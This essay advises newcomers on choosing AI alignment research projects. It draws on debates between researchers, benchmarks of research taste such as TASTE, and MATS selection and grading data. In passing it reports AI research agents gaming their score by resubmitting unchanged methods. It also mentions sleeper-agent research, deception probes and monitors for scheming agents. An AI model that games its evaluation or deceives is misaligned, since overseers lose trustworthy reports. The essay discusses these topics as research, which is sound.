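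### Working forward and working backward

Some experienced researchers choose serious projects in a similar way. In *How I select alignment research projects*, Ethan Perez describes two approaches. Working backward, he starts with a problem and looks for a way to solve it. Working forward, he starts with something that seems to be giving interesting results and works out its importance at the same time or later. Perez works at Anthropic and collaborates with fellows from MATS and another fellowship, so many newcomers encounter his approach.

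For example, a newcomer might wonder whether a model can tell when it is being tested. He starts by asking a model some questions rather than reading everything on the subject. If the answers are interesting, he writes up a day's experiments and briefly explains why they might matter. He then shares the document and decides from the comments whether to continue. The most useful comment at this stage is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it succeeded.

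Perez gets wary when an experiment takes more than a day to give a result, and more so when the first experiment needs a month of preparation. In one project he was paying people to write test questions, and each round took about a week. He got impatient and spent a weekend getting a language model to write them instead. By the end of the weekend he had hundreds of working tests.

Wentworth, who had mentored the fellows behind True Names, commented that he would not hold Perez up as an example of choosing good projects. He summarised Perez's method as doing what seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. He expected such projects to produce publications and discussion but make almost no difference, because someone else would probably have done something similar. On this view, researchers should start from the main obstacles and work backward, because if they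 work forward from what is easy, they have no particular reason to run into those obstacles.

Perez replied that he should have included several caveats. He said people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He also uses the backward approach himself, for instance in work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately train to hide bad behaviour. But he believes some existing research agendas are promising and understaffed, so one person working fast and well might double the good work on an agenda. He said anyone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising or already crowded should ignore his advice.

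He suspected the two of them disagreed about whether alignment is short of good ideas or of people to carry them out. This seems right, and a newcomer can ask the same question about a particular topic. Dozens of people were already improving SAEs in 2024, so one more added little. A question that several researchers have called important and nobody has tried to answer is a much better place to work forward.

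Perez had already said in the interview that working purely forward is probably less effective for junior researchers unless a mentor can tell them whether the general direction makes sense. Without a mentor, they may get quick results and have nobody to tell them that the results don't matter. But his main advice was still to experiment sooner. He had seen many junior researchers spend a month reading about alignment, find a convincing criticism of every idea, and lose the motivation to try any of them.

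### The streetlight objection

In December 2024, Wentworth extended his complaint to most of the field in what he called a postmortem. He compared alignment researchers to the drunk in the joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that they work on problems where progress is easy and avoid the ones that need to be solved.

He explained how this could happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. She learns why it is hard, realises she has got nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob spends the same few months on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. He produces small working examples, feels he is making progress, and stays. If many people go through this, the field will gradually fill with people like Bob.

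Wentworth wanted to recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. In his experience, people usually start making progress on the hard parts by noticing a resemblance to something they already understand, then applying the same tools.

One commenter rejected the example, arguing that the well-known objections to both approaches concern worst cases and don't show that an imperfect combination of methods would fail. On this view, Alice may have given up at the first difficulty, in which case Bob was right to carry on.

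Another compared Wentworth to the language researchers who spent years insisting that neural networks learned only surface patterns, and that larger networks were therefore not progress towards intelligence. The work they thought shallow turned out to matter a great deal. Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but he worried that in alignment the poor work also attracted the most attention. He proposed asking whether a result would still be relevant once the rest of the problem had been solved. By that standard, he thought interpretability might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

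The most important reply for newcomers was that someone working on the hardest theoretical questions gets little feedback on whether their work is leading to anything useful, and may end up with elegant mathematics that applies to no real system. Alice at least realized that she was stuck, but a less perceptive newcomer might spend the same months building an overly grand theory.

A doctoral student in physics, the sort of person Wentworth hoped to attract, also joined the discussion. The student had no concrete ideas for research, and the only lead they could find was to apply to MATS, which they feared would mean working on problems that are easy to study rather than those that matter most. Someone advised them not to let the existing field influence them too much and to think through the problems of minds and AI from scratch. That advice might suit a very unusual student, but it would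 leave most without a first step.

Wentworth's account of Alice and Bob is an illustration, and he doesn't say how many people have followed either path. Still, the mechanism is believable, and the popularity of SAEs fits it well. A newcomer can take the warning seriously without copying Alice, because a hard problem often has a part they can test quickly.

Smith and colleagues think the main obstacle to detecting deception is the lack of trustworthy examples. A newcomer could take fifty transcripts from an existing deception test, rewrite them so that the listener already knows the truth, and see whether the model changes its story. If it still tells the same lie, it may be responding out of habit rather than trying to mislead the listener, and a probe that does well on the test may not help detect strategic deception. This would take a week or two, about as long as training another probe,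 and it would check whether the examples show real deception, which most probe projects take for granted.

### When AI agents can do the well-specified projects

Perez's argument for working forward depends on there being good ideas that still need people to carry them out. But AI agents can now do much of this work when a problem has a clear score.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each failure had three to five public benchmarks, and five agents worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier work and the other agents' results, propose a training method, spend about half an hour training a small model, and receive a score. Methods that significantly damaged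 the model's general abilities didn't count.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen and models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, plus the computing for training, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

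The contest favored the agents. The researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore avoid treating it as a direct comparison. Still, a newcomer is unlikely to do better than researchers who had already published on the failure in question. Newcomers who follow the usual advice about first steps also tend to end up with this same setup of a public benchmark, a small model and an experiment that takes half an hour.

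Reducing sycophancy on four public benchmarks is therefore still good practice, but it has become a weak choice for a project meant as a contribution. The most obvious thing a newcomer could add that the agents lacked is a new benchmark, because agents need a score to improve, and some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for them. When agents worked against only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise, so the choice of benchmarks also affects whether the results are useful. A newcomer could start with a few transcripts of a recently noticed misbehaviour and try to build a test that reliably elicits it without the model detecting that it is being tested.

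A newcomer who uses agents also has to check their work. Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, is about checking answers. It separates "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Others, such as deciding what a falling deception score implies about a model's behaviour in real use, are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically flawed.

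Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes on such tasks that people have trouble noticing, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might, for example, save a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals to the model that it is being tested. And if ten papers by similar agents all rely on the same mistaken assumption, a reader who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

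For a newcomer with a well-specified problem, this means the specification needs as much attention as the solution. If an agent can produce a better score within days, the newcomer can spend the following week checking whether the score measures what it is supposed to. Human judgment is unreliable on these tasks, and a beginner's probably is too, so they will need an expert or a known answer to check themselves against.

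Some of the follow-up projects that Bowkis and colleagues suggest have a known answer to check results against. In one, a team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with help from AI agents. A newcomer could try a small version in two weeks by planting one error in each of ten short reports, mixing them with ten sound ones, and counting how many errors a few readers catch. Other projects measure how much a method of supervision helps non-experts with tasks that only experts could otherwise check. Newcomers have an advantage here because they can easily find non-experts among their friends.

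Bowkis and colleagues also list choosing research directions as a task that is hard to supervise. This is consistent with the finding that agents did equally well without human ideas, because Chen and colleagues had already chosen the ten failures and the benchmarks. The agents were choosing only among ways to improve a score.

The same is true of the deception experiment. An agent could probably train the probes and run both comparisons in a day or two. The newcomer could then use most of the two weeks to read the hundred pressured lies and check how many are really lies.

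## Whether good problem choice can be recognised and learned

An AI agent will train a deception probe in a day even if the newcomer has chosen a kind of lie that isn't worth detecting. Choosing a worthwhile problem takes *research taste*, judgment that newcomers have had little chance to develop.

### What research taste consists of

Neel Nanda's idea of research taste includes choosing problems, noticing which odd results deserve a second look, and judging whether an experiment will settle a question or leave it in dispute. He thinks talent plays a part but that people mostly learn taste, and he divides it into four ingredients: intuition, a conceptual framework, a strategic picture and conviction.

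Suppose a newcomer plans to check whether a deception probe trained on English lies also works in Portuguese. Her *intuition* is the quick feeling that this is a neat project. Her *conceptual framework* is what she knows about models and methods, which lets her explain or overrule that feeling. If she knows that models often represent an idea similarly across languages, she will expect the probe to work, so success would teach her little. Her *strategic picture* is her sense of which problems matter and what other people have tried, and it might lead her to ask whether any developer worries about a model that lies only in Portuguese. Her *conviction* is the belief in a direction that keeps her going when the first probe fails because of a bug.

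A newcomer can improve her conceptual framework by reading, but intuition comes mainly from seeing how ideas turn out, and that feedback is slow. Conviction doesn't depend on evidence, so it usually develops first. Nanda advises newcomers to write down beforehand what they expect to happen and why they think the idea is good, so they can later see which part of their reasoning was wrong.

He also warns that taste from other fields often carries over poorly and may come with bad habits. An engineer with twenty years of experience may therefore be right to feel confident in their old job but still judge alignment problems poorly.

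Learning from finished projects alone is slow. Suppose a newcomer completes three projects a year, predicts whether each will succeed, and is right about seven of the first ten. Those ten projects take more than three years, and someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 17% of the time, so the newcomer still couldn't be confident of having any taste. Published papers provide examples faster, but they are a biased sample because people rarely publish the ideas that looked just as good and failed.

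### Practising on a mentor's judgment

Interpretability researcher Chris Olah starts from the same difficulty in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). He suggests ways to get feedback on many more ideas, accepting that it will be less reliable than trying them. In one exercise, a researcher lists ideas and asks a mentor they respect to rate each from 1 to 10. After some reflection, the two discuss the ideas they still disagree on.

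It probably helps if the newcomer rates the ideas first. Suppose the mentor thinks half of 30 ideas are good, and the newcomer has sorted 21 of the 30 the same way. Coin flips would match at least that many only about 2% of the time. If the mentor's ratings are worth matching, an afternoon of this gives the newcomer better evidence about their own judgment than three years of projects would.

Nanda recommends something similar for smaller decisions. Before asking a mentor whether to run experiment A or experiment B, the newcomer predicts the answer and the reason for it. If the mentor chooses the other experiment, the newcomer tries to find out what the mentor knew or noticed, restates the mentor's reasoning in their own words, and asks what is missing. Restating the reasoning is worth doing even after a correct prediction, since the newcomer may have been right for a different reason.

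Another of Olah's exercises, which doesn't need a mentor, is to see how one's untried ideas turn out when other people try them. Someone who brainstorms a lot has tens or hundreds of ideas for every one they try, and other people will eventually try some of the rest. Seeing one's own idea in somebody else's paper is unpleasant, but the researcher learns how it turned out without doing the work, and from an experiment instead of an opinion.

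Some researchers who replied to Olah on Twitter distrusted mentors' opinions. Christian Szegedy said most of his errors in research came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected, and most of his best work began with ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be giving advice now. Sergey Gorbunov told junior researchers not to listen to established ones, then pointed out that this advice could be used against itself.

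The evidence for the exercises is thin. Olah thinks they helped him and the occasional person he mentored, and says he is hardly an expert. The rating exercise also teaches the newcomer only one person's preferences if another good mentor would have rated the same thirty ideas quite differently.

### Whether experts agree on which projects are good

The best evidence on this question in AI safety comes from *TASTE*, a benchmark that Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built to test how well AI models judge safety research proposals. They had no correct answers to compare the models' judgments with, so they first had to find out how much researchers agree.

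They started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated each one, then wrote new proposals in response to the questions. The result was 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, an AI safety research centre, scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers had six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

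Baig and colleagues then took pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored differently and checked how often researchers from the other discussion pair preferred the same proposal. Random choices would agree half the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
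| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance, and discussion didn't change that. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher felt strongly confident after discussing the proposals.

The benchmark therefore uses only the clearest cases. Each label comes from one researcher who was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of 166. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. To estimate how well a human expert would do, they compared the labels with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the labeller's discussion, and found 77% agreement. On the 50 pairs where a single such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

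A newcomer choosing between two reasonable ideas is probably not facing one of these clear cases. A mentor's mild preference may be a poor guide to what the next mentor would think, but a strong preference that the mentor still holds after discussing it deserves weight. Newcomers can easily ask mentors how sure they are.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. But in 17% one of them had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. Clearer writing might have prevented many of the last three groups, which make up about a third of the total. A newcomer who gets a low rating can start by checking that the mentor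 understood the idea.

Nobody carried out the 135 projects, so we can't tell from the labels whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research. Experts can agree on a judgement that turns out to be wrong. In early 2024, for example, a panel of interpretability researchers might well have preferred a better sparse autoencoder to most of the alternatives. The raters also sometimes judged work outside their own specialities, and a commenter on *TASTE* estimated that they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

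The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs when it reasoned at length and on 48% when it reasoned briefly. The margin of error was roughly 10 percentage points, so even 60% is only narrowly better than chance, and no other model clearly beat chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so skill at other work doesn't seem to carry over reliably to judging proposals. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions told raters not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose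 by 17 percentage points. A newcomer who describes a goal to a chatbot and asks which of two projects is better may likewise get the one that best matches the wording of the goal.

One reader objected that the researchers had discussed their scores while the models had not. The benchmark's lead author agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

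Studies outside AI safety also find limited agreement between people judging research. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 AI-written research proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five people compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two of them preferred the same report 58% of the time.

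An AI judge in the second study agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other, and with the majority of the five on eight of the ten pairs. This can happen if each expert's choice is partly a shared view of quality and partly noise, since a judge close to the shared view will match a typical expert better than another noisy expert does. The result suggests that a newcomer would learn more from three people's brief opinions than from one person's long one. But ten pairs are weak evidence that an AI judge could replace those people, and the *TASTE* results suggest otherwise.

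Researchers disagree about finished work too. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (May 2026), Braun wished the typical safety researcher would take on much more ambitious problems, and thanked people whose ambitious projects hadn't worked out. He had planned to list such projects but became uncomfortable deciding which to include. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, replied that he couldn't tell whether he agreed without knowing which projects Braun meant. Shlegeris was glad people had tried the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work. But he thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers, had probably been bad for the field because of what its researchers could have been doing instead. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse.

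By then, researchers had spent years on interpretability and published many results. The two could still disagree about its value because that depends on what the same researchers would otherwise have achieved, which no experiment on a model can show. Finished projects therefore give a newcomer less feedback on strategic judgment than on whether a method worked.

### What mentors at MATS select for

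Experts who disagree about proposals may still recognise people who judge proposals well. MATS tried to test for this skill directly when it chose fellows for summer 2026. Many of its empirical streams tested applicants' research taste by asking them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. Streams then ranked the applicants they wanted, and those near the top received offers. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the test scores of 393 applicants with the streams' decisions about whom to rank.

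The test predicted ranking with an AUC of 0.634 (95% confidence interval 0.570 to 0.694), meaning a randomly chosen ranked applicant would outscore a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time. The streams ranked 47% of the applicants whose answers MATS graded as exceeding expectations and 12% of those graded below expectations.

The score was almost uncorrelated (0.03) with the general application score, which combines research, technical and soft skills and predicted ranking about equally well. The test might therefore measure something that the rest of the application misses. But the streams also appear to have seen the scores. MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools on the test, and their average score was about the same as the top group's. The streams ranked only three of them, and MATS's explanation is that they disregarded the score when there was evidence of cheating.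 If mentors normally took the score into account, it would predict their rankings to some extent even if it had nothing to do with taste.

Each stream also decided whether to use the test, and another 398 applicants reached the same stage without taking it. They had weaker applications on average, and the streams ranked 11% of them, compared with 26% of those who took the test. MATS thinks this selection makes the AUC look too high. The selection could also have made the AUC look too low, because a test is usually worse at separating people who are already similar.

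As a second measure, MATS asked applicants to put a set of AI risks in order and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS calls this a theory-of-change score, though it doesn't test whether applicants can connect a project to any of the risks. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that the streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by this score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth.

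MATS attributes most of this difference to earlier stages, in which language models screened and scored the applications before any mentor saw them. The score was still somewhat related to the streams' own choices among the 791 empirical applicants who reached the mentors, with an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the whole pool. The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant reported, such as courses or research programmes, predicted almost nothing, with an AUC of 0.525.

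Knowing the field's view of AI risk probably helps people choose problems. But someone with an unusual but well-argued ordering would get a low score, as would someone who had never thought about the subject. A programme that relied heavily on such a score might select fellows who agree with its staff about risk, regardless of how well they judge projects.

Both analyses measure which applicants the mentors selected, not how good the applicants' research turned out to be. They are undated and appear on a site other than MATS's own. MATS does ask mentors to rate fellows later, but MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* has no ratings yet for the summer 2026 cohort. For earlier cohorts, applications predicted the ratings poorly. The ratings also average scores for skill in the fellow's area, execution of the research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims,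 so a fellow who carried out a mentor's idea very well could score highly on all four without choosing a problem.

### Choosing questions in other fields

Researchers in other fields have run larger studies of how ideas are judged, often to see whether AI could do the judging. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses 25,139 ratings that scientists gave to research ideas. Three AI models received the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists, and the best of them could search the literature. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality rated. The three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

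*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six language models with the work that research communities pursued in four areas, some established and some new. As a group, the proposals drew on a wide range of earlier papers and took up the same tasks and methods as the human researchers, but they rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. The models reached only 18% of the human level on a measure of how well the ideas matched.

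Newcomers to alignment have a similar weakness, if Hubinger was right that those who wanted to use AI to align AI had named an entire research topic rather than a specific approach. Learning which topics a field cares about is fairly easy, but turning one into an approach that might work takes more detailed knowledge. The AI proposals were also weakest here. Experts reviewed them alongside papers from 2026 without knowing which were which, and rated the proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success.

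Judging taste by whether it matches what a community goes on to do is imperfect, because a brilliant idea that everybody overlooked would count as a miss. Zhong and colleagues looked for such ideas and found that the expert reviewers gave their lowest ratings to AI proposals that matched no human paper. They took this as a sign that most of those ideas were weak rather than neglected. They are probably right, but reviewers from the same community might undervalue an idea for the same reasons their colleagues overlooked it.

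AI models do far better when someone else supplies the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave them eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing their experiments needed to match a human expert's result. The tested model designed each experiment and interpreted the outcome, while a second AI agent wrote the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. The human standard was the best attempt at each problem from a group of 24 experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt.

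In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) similarly found that the newest AI models designed better political economy studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

The difference may arise because researchers notice a badly designed experiment much sooner than a bad question. A newcomer can therefore reasonably let a model propose the controls for an experiment, but should ask several people whether the question is worth answering.

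## How mentors and programmes steer the choice

Newcomers in a mentored programme can ask several people for advice on choosing a project, but those people have often made much of the choice already. Staff can influence it when they select mentors. They or the mentors can then assign a project, offer a list, review a proposal the newcomer has written, or ask the newcomer to justify a project that has already started. Stepping in earlier prevents more bad projects but leaves newcomers fewer decisions to learn from.

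### Choosing the mentors

For the winter 2024–25 MATS cohort, 87 people applied to be mentors. Together they asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take 80. MATS had 12 advisors from AI companies, non-profits, policy institutes and funders rate the applicants from 1 to 10. It generally accepted those who averaged at least 7, along with some between 5 and 7 who would widen the range of research. MATS calls this a "chain of trust", in which its staff pick the advisors, the advisors pick the mentors, the mentors pick the fellows, and the fellows often pick the specific projects.

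A mentor with an established line of research can usually suggest a first experiment, so careful selection of mentors does a lot to prevent overly grand projects. It does less to prevent projects that do not bear on safety, because the advisors rate mentors and research directions rather than individual projects. For example, work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a whole had a theory of impact, but many of the small improvements to them did not.

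Outsiders also have trouble checking how mentors are chosen. One reader complained that the number of advisors who came from AI companies or worked on control was not enough information to judge the process. MATS had withheld the advisors' names to encourage candid ratings, but later published ten of the twelve. They include Nanda, Perez and Shlegeris, so some of the best-known sources of advice on choosing projects also help choose the mentors. Advisors must declare conflicts of interest, and MATS disregards their ratings of themselves.

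### Assigned projects and lists

Some mentors choose the project themselves. In an autumn 2026 stream at MATS, all the fellows work on one project, building monitors that catch AI agents scheming. The mentor advises them to spend all their working time on it and hopes that within a few weeks they will understand it better than the mentor.

A fellow in this stream is very unlikely to end up with an overly grand project. But whether the work bears on safety depends almost entirely on the mentor, and a fellow could do the work well without ever asking whether it does. MATS tries to prevent this by telling applicants to its empirical track that they should be able to explain both why their work reduces risk and whether it will lead to a publication.

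Other programmes give newcomers a list of projects to choose from. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research, or SPAR, is a part-time remote programme that advertised more than 130 projects for spring 2026. Mentors write the proposals, and newcomers apply to those they like. SPAR looks for projects that fit into three months, at 5 to 20 hours a week for each newcomer, and that have a clear theory of impact. In principle, these criteria screen out projects that are too grand or do not bear on safety before newcomers see the list.

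How well a programme steers newcomers depends on how good its mentors' proposals are. SPAR typically expects mentors to have about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, so someone who chose their own first alignment project last year may now be writing one for somebody else. SPAR asks its more junior mentors to stay close to their existing research. This makes them more likely to know what is feasible, but they may also pass on a topic they never had good reasons to choose.

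In Anthropic's fellows programme, the company's researchers pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with a mentor over four months. The questions have to fit the company's research priorities, so it is often obvious who would use the answer. When it advertised its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. That suggests most of the projects were feasible, but it doesn't show that they made anything safer. A list built around one company's priorities may also leave out questions that matter mainly to a regulator or a competitor.

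LASR Labs gives newcomers more practice in judging proposed projects. In the programme that starts in January 2027, participants will spend the first week learning about and criticising a handful of projects. They will then state their preferences, and LASR will match them into teams. LASR says every project will address a concrete threat model, and warns applicants that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter.

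Fellows in the Anthropic stream at MATS also get about a week to choose, but they can spend it trying out the projects that researchers have pitched. Trying a project is a good way to find out whether it has a tractable first step, while a week of criticism is better for finding out whether the result would matter. A week may be enough to rule out a bad project, but neither approach is likely to identify the best one, since the researchers in the *TASTE* study mostly couldn't agree on which of two proposals was better.

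Once LASR has formed the teams, they have 12 weeks to write and submit a paper. The deadline discourages them from expanding the project beyond what they can finish. But a team that realises in week six that nobody needs its result still has a strong reason to carry on.

### Reviewing a newcomer's own idea

AI Safety Camp lets people propose projects and then recruit a team. For its January to April 2026 round, it promised everyone who applied on time at least one call about their proposal. Applicants had three weeks after the first deadline to revise their proposals, and the organisers judged only the final version. They looked at the theory of impact, the plan, the possible harms and the applicant's ability to lead the project, and ruled out anything they thought would advance AI capabilities more than safety.

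AI Safety Camp's organisers suggest that someone with a very ambitious project pick a smaller goal within it for the three months of the programme. Its proposal template has prompts for the most and least ambitious versions of the project, a backup plan, and what must be true of advanced AI or society for the theory of impact to work. Writing down the least ambitious version could help someone with an overly grand project find a first step without giving up the larger aim.

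This design can catch both failures while leaving most of the choice to the newcomer, but it depends heavily on the reviewer. The camp pairs each applicant with the organiser whose ideas best match theirs, which makes the reviewer less likely to misunderstand the proposal but more likely to share its blind spots. However, the camp also asks past project leads and a few other people for comments.

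Many newcomers can't use this route because the camp requires people who lead research projects to have some research experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier safety programme. Those without it can join a team, but they then choose from a list of other people's projects.

### Changing course midway

MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors every week to help with strategy and stalled projects. MATS first tried this in 2023, with fellows supervised by Perez. The manager asked each fellow how the project was going and what was holding it up, then reported back to Perez. He said he wished they had started sooner.

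Those questions are well suited to finding an overly grand project, because a fellow with no next step will struggle to answer them. But a fellow who is steadily improving a score irrelevant to safety can report good progress every week, so the manager would also have to ask what the score is for. At least one fellow in the following cohort said their manager had encouraged them to think about this.

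Changing projects can also make it harder to build a publication record. In summer 2023, more fellows named their publication record as a career obstacle at the end of MATS than at the beginning. In the next cohort, the reverse was true. MATS suggested that the later fellows had concentrated on publishable projects instead of changing direction repeatedly. This may have helped their careers, but some of the changes they avoided might have led to more useful research.

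### The MATS research plan

MATS fellows have to justify their projects in writing mainly in the research plan. In summer 2024, MATS asked for two to five pages by 19 July and estimated that writing them would take five to eight hours. Fellows described a threat model and explained how their project might reduce that risk, how it might fail and why they had chosen it. They also listed what they would do during the programme and what they might do afterwards. A team could submit a single plan.

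Graders awarded up to 100 points:

| Part of the plan | Points | What graders looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 20 | Whether the fellow explains how much the project could reduce the risk, whether that is feasible, and whether others are neglecting it |
| Theory of impact | 40 | A reasonable mechanism, the main assumptions, and plans for failure or misuse |
| Activities and outputs | 40 | Specific, achievable work with a timetable, and results that would show whether the project had succeeded |

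An overly grand project should lose most of the last 40 points, and one irrelevant to safety should lose many of the first 60. But many of those 60 points are for a clear explanation, and only one question is about whether the mechanism seems reasonable. The rubric also has no question about who would use the result. A fellow who writes well could therefore score highly for a project that no developer or government would act on.

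The plan also comes late. In winter 2023–24, fellows submitted it halfway through a ten-week research phase, and ten MATS alumni graded it. In its 2024 instructions, MATS promised feedback only by the end of the summer programme, too late to change the main project. During the programme, fellows could therefore benefit only from writing the plan or discussing it with a mentor or research manager. For summer 2026, MATS still described the plan as something fellows traditionally submit midway.

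Fellows who want another six months of funding have another reason to defend the project they already have. MATS modelled the plan on an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which has paid for many fellows' extensions. In 2024, MATS gave the most weight to the mentor's assessment when deciding who could continue. By January 2026, it was basing that decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones. The rubric does give credit for admitting uncertainty, but these fellows may still be reluctant to write that the project was a mistake.

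### What the grades predicted

MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares the grades from three cohorts with mentors' ratings of the same fellows and with the fellows' later publications. It uses rank correlations, where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Cohort | Correlation with mentor's rating | Correlation with having published | Correlation with number of publications |
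|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.23 (72 fellows) | 0.08 (76 fellows) | 0.03 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.11 (98 fellows) | −0.03 (100 fellows) | −0.04 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 0.06 (86 fellows) | 0.04 (87 fellows) | 0.04 |

Even in the first cohort, the grades accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how mentors ranked the fellows (0.23² ≈ 0.05). MATS points out that the correlation fell with each cohort, but the samples are small and the decline could easily be chance. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 0 to 0.44 for the first cohort and about −0.15 to 0.27 for the third. MATS also changed the rubric for the third cohort.

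The publication figures are weaker evidence. MATS did the analysis in May 2026, so the third cohort had had very little time to publish. A fellow can also publish a paper from a project that is irrelevant to safety, and a grader who correctly marked that project down would weaken the correlation.

MATS suggests that noise may explain the weak results, or that graders and mentors may value different things. A grader might reward a project for addressing a serious risk while a mentor rewards the fellow for running experiments quickly and well, so the two could disagree without either being wrong.

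Mentors' ratings are also a poor way to tell who chose a good problem. Mentors score fellows on four separate qualities, but MATS found that a single factor explains 60% to 70% of the variation in those scores. It interprets this as a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. Some fellows may instead be good at everything, but the ratings would be just as unhelpful for judging their choice of problem.

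The grades also have problems. If a mentor assigned the project, a good plan may mostly reflect the mentor's idea. Teammates who submit a joint plan share one grade, even if their mentor thinks much more highly of one than the other. If two graders would disagree about a plan as often as the *TASTE* researchers disagreed about proposals, the grade would be too noisy to predict much.

MATS recommends keeping the plan as a "forcing function", a task that makes fellows think about their project, but not relying on its grade as a measure of their performance. The advice about the grade follows from the correlations. Keeping the plan may well be right too, but the correlations can't show whether writing one improves a project. MATS could test this by randomly assigning half of a cohort to write the plan in week two and the rest in week five, then comparing how many in each group changed course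 and which group's projects outside reviewers preferred.

### Whether fellows think they improve

MATS asked fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort to rate themselves out of ten at the start and end of the programme. Their average rating rose by 1.35 points for research taste and 1.25 for building a theory of impact. They reported larger gains in technical skill (1.53) and knowledge of other research agendas (1.93).

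On the taste scale, a 5 meant a fellow could tell when they were stuck but couldn't necessarily find a better direction. An 8 meant they could usually find and pursue good directions independently. The average gain would take someone a little less than halfway from 5 to 8, which would be impressive for ten weeks if accurate.

But people are poor judges of their own taste, and a fellow who has discovered how hard it is to choose a problem might rate themselves lower at the end despite having improved. There was also no comparison group. About a quarter of the fellows said that without MATS they would have spent the winter on alignment research with no mentor, and they would presumably have learned something from that too. Mentors rated the fellows' taste at 7.2 on average, but only once, halfway through, so their ratings can't show any change.

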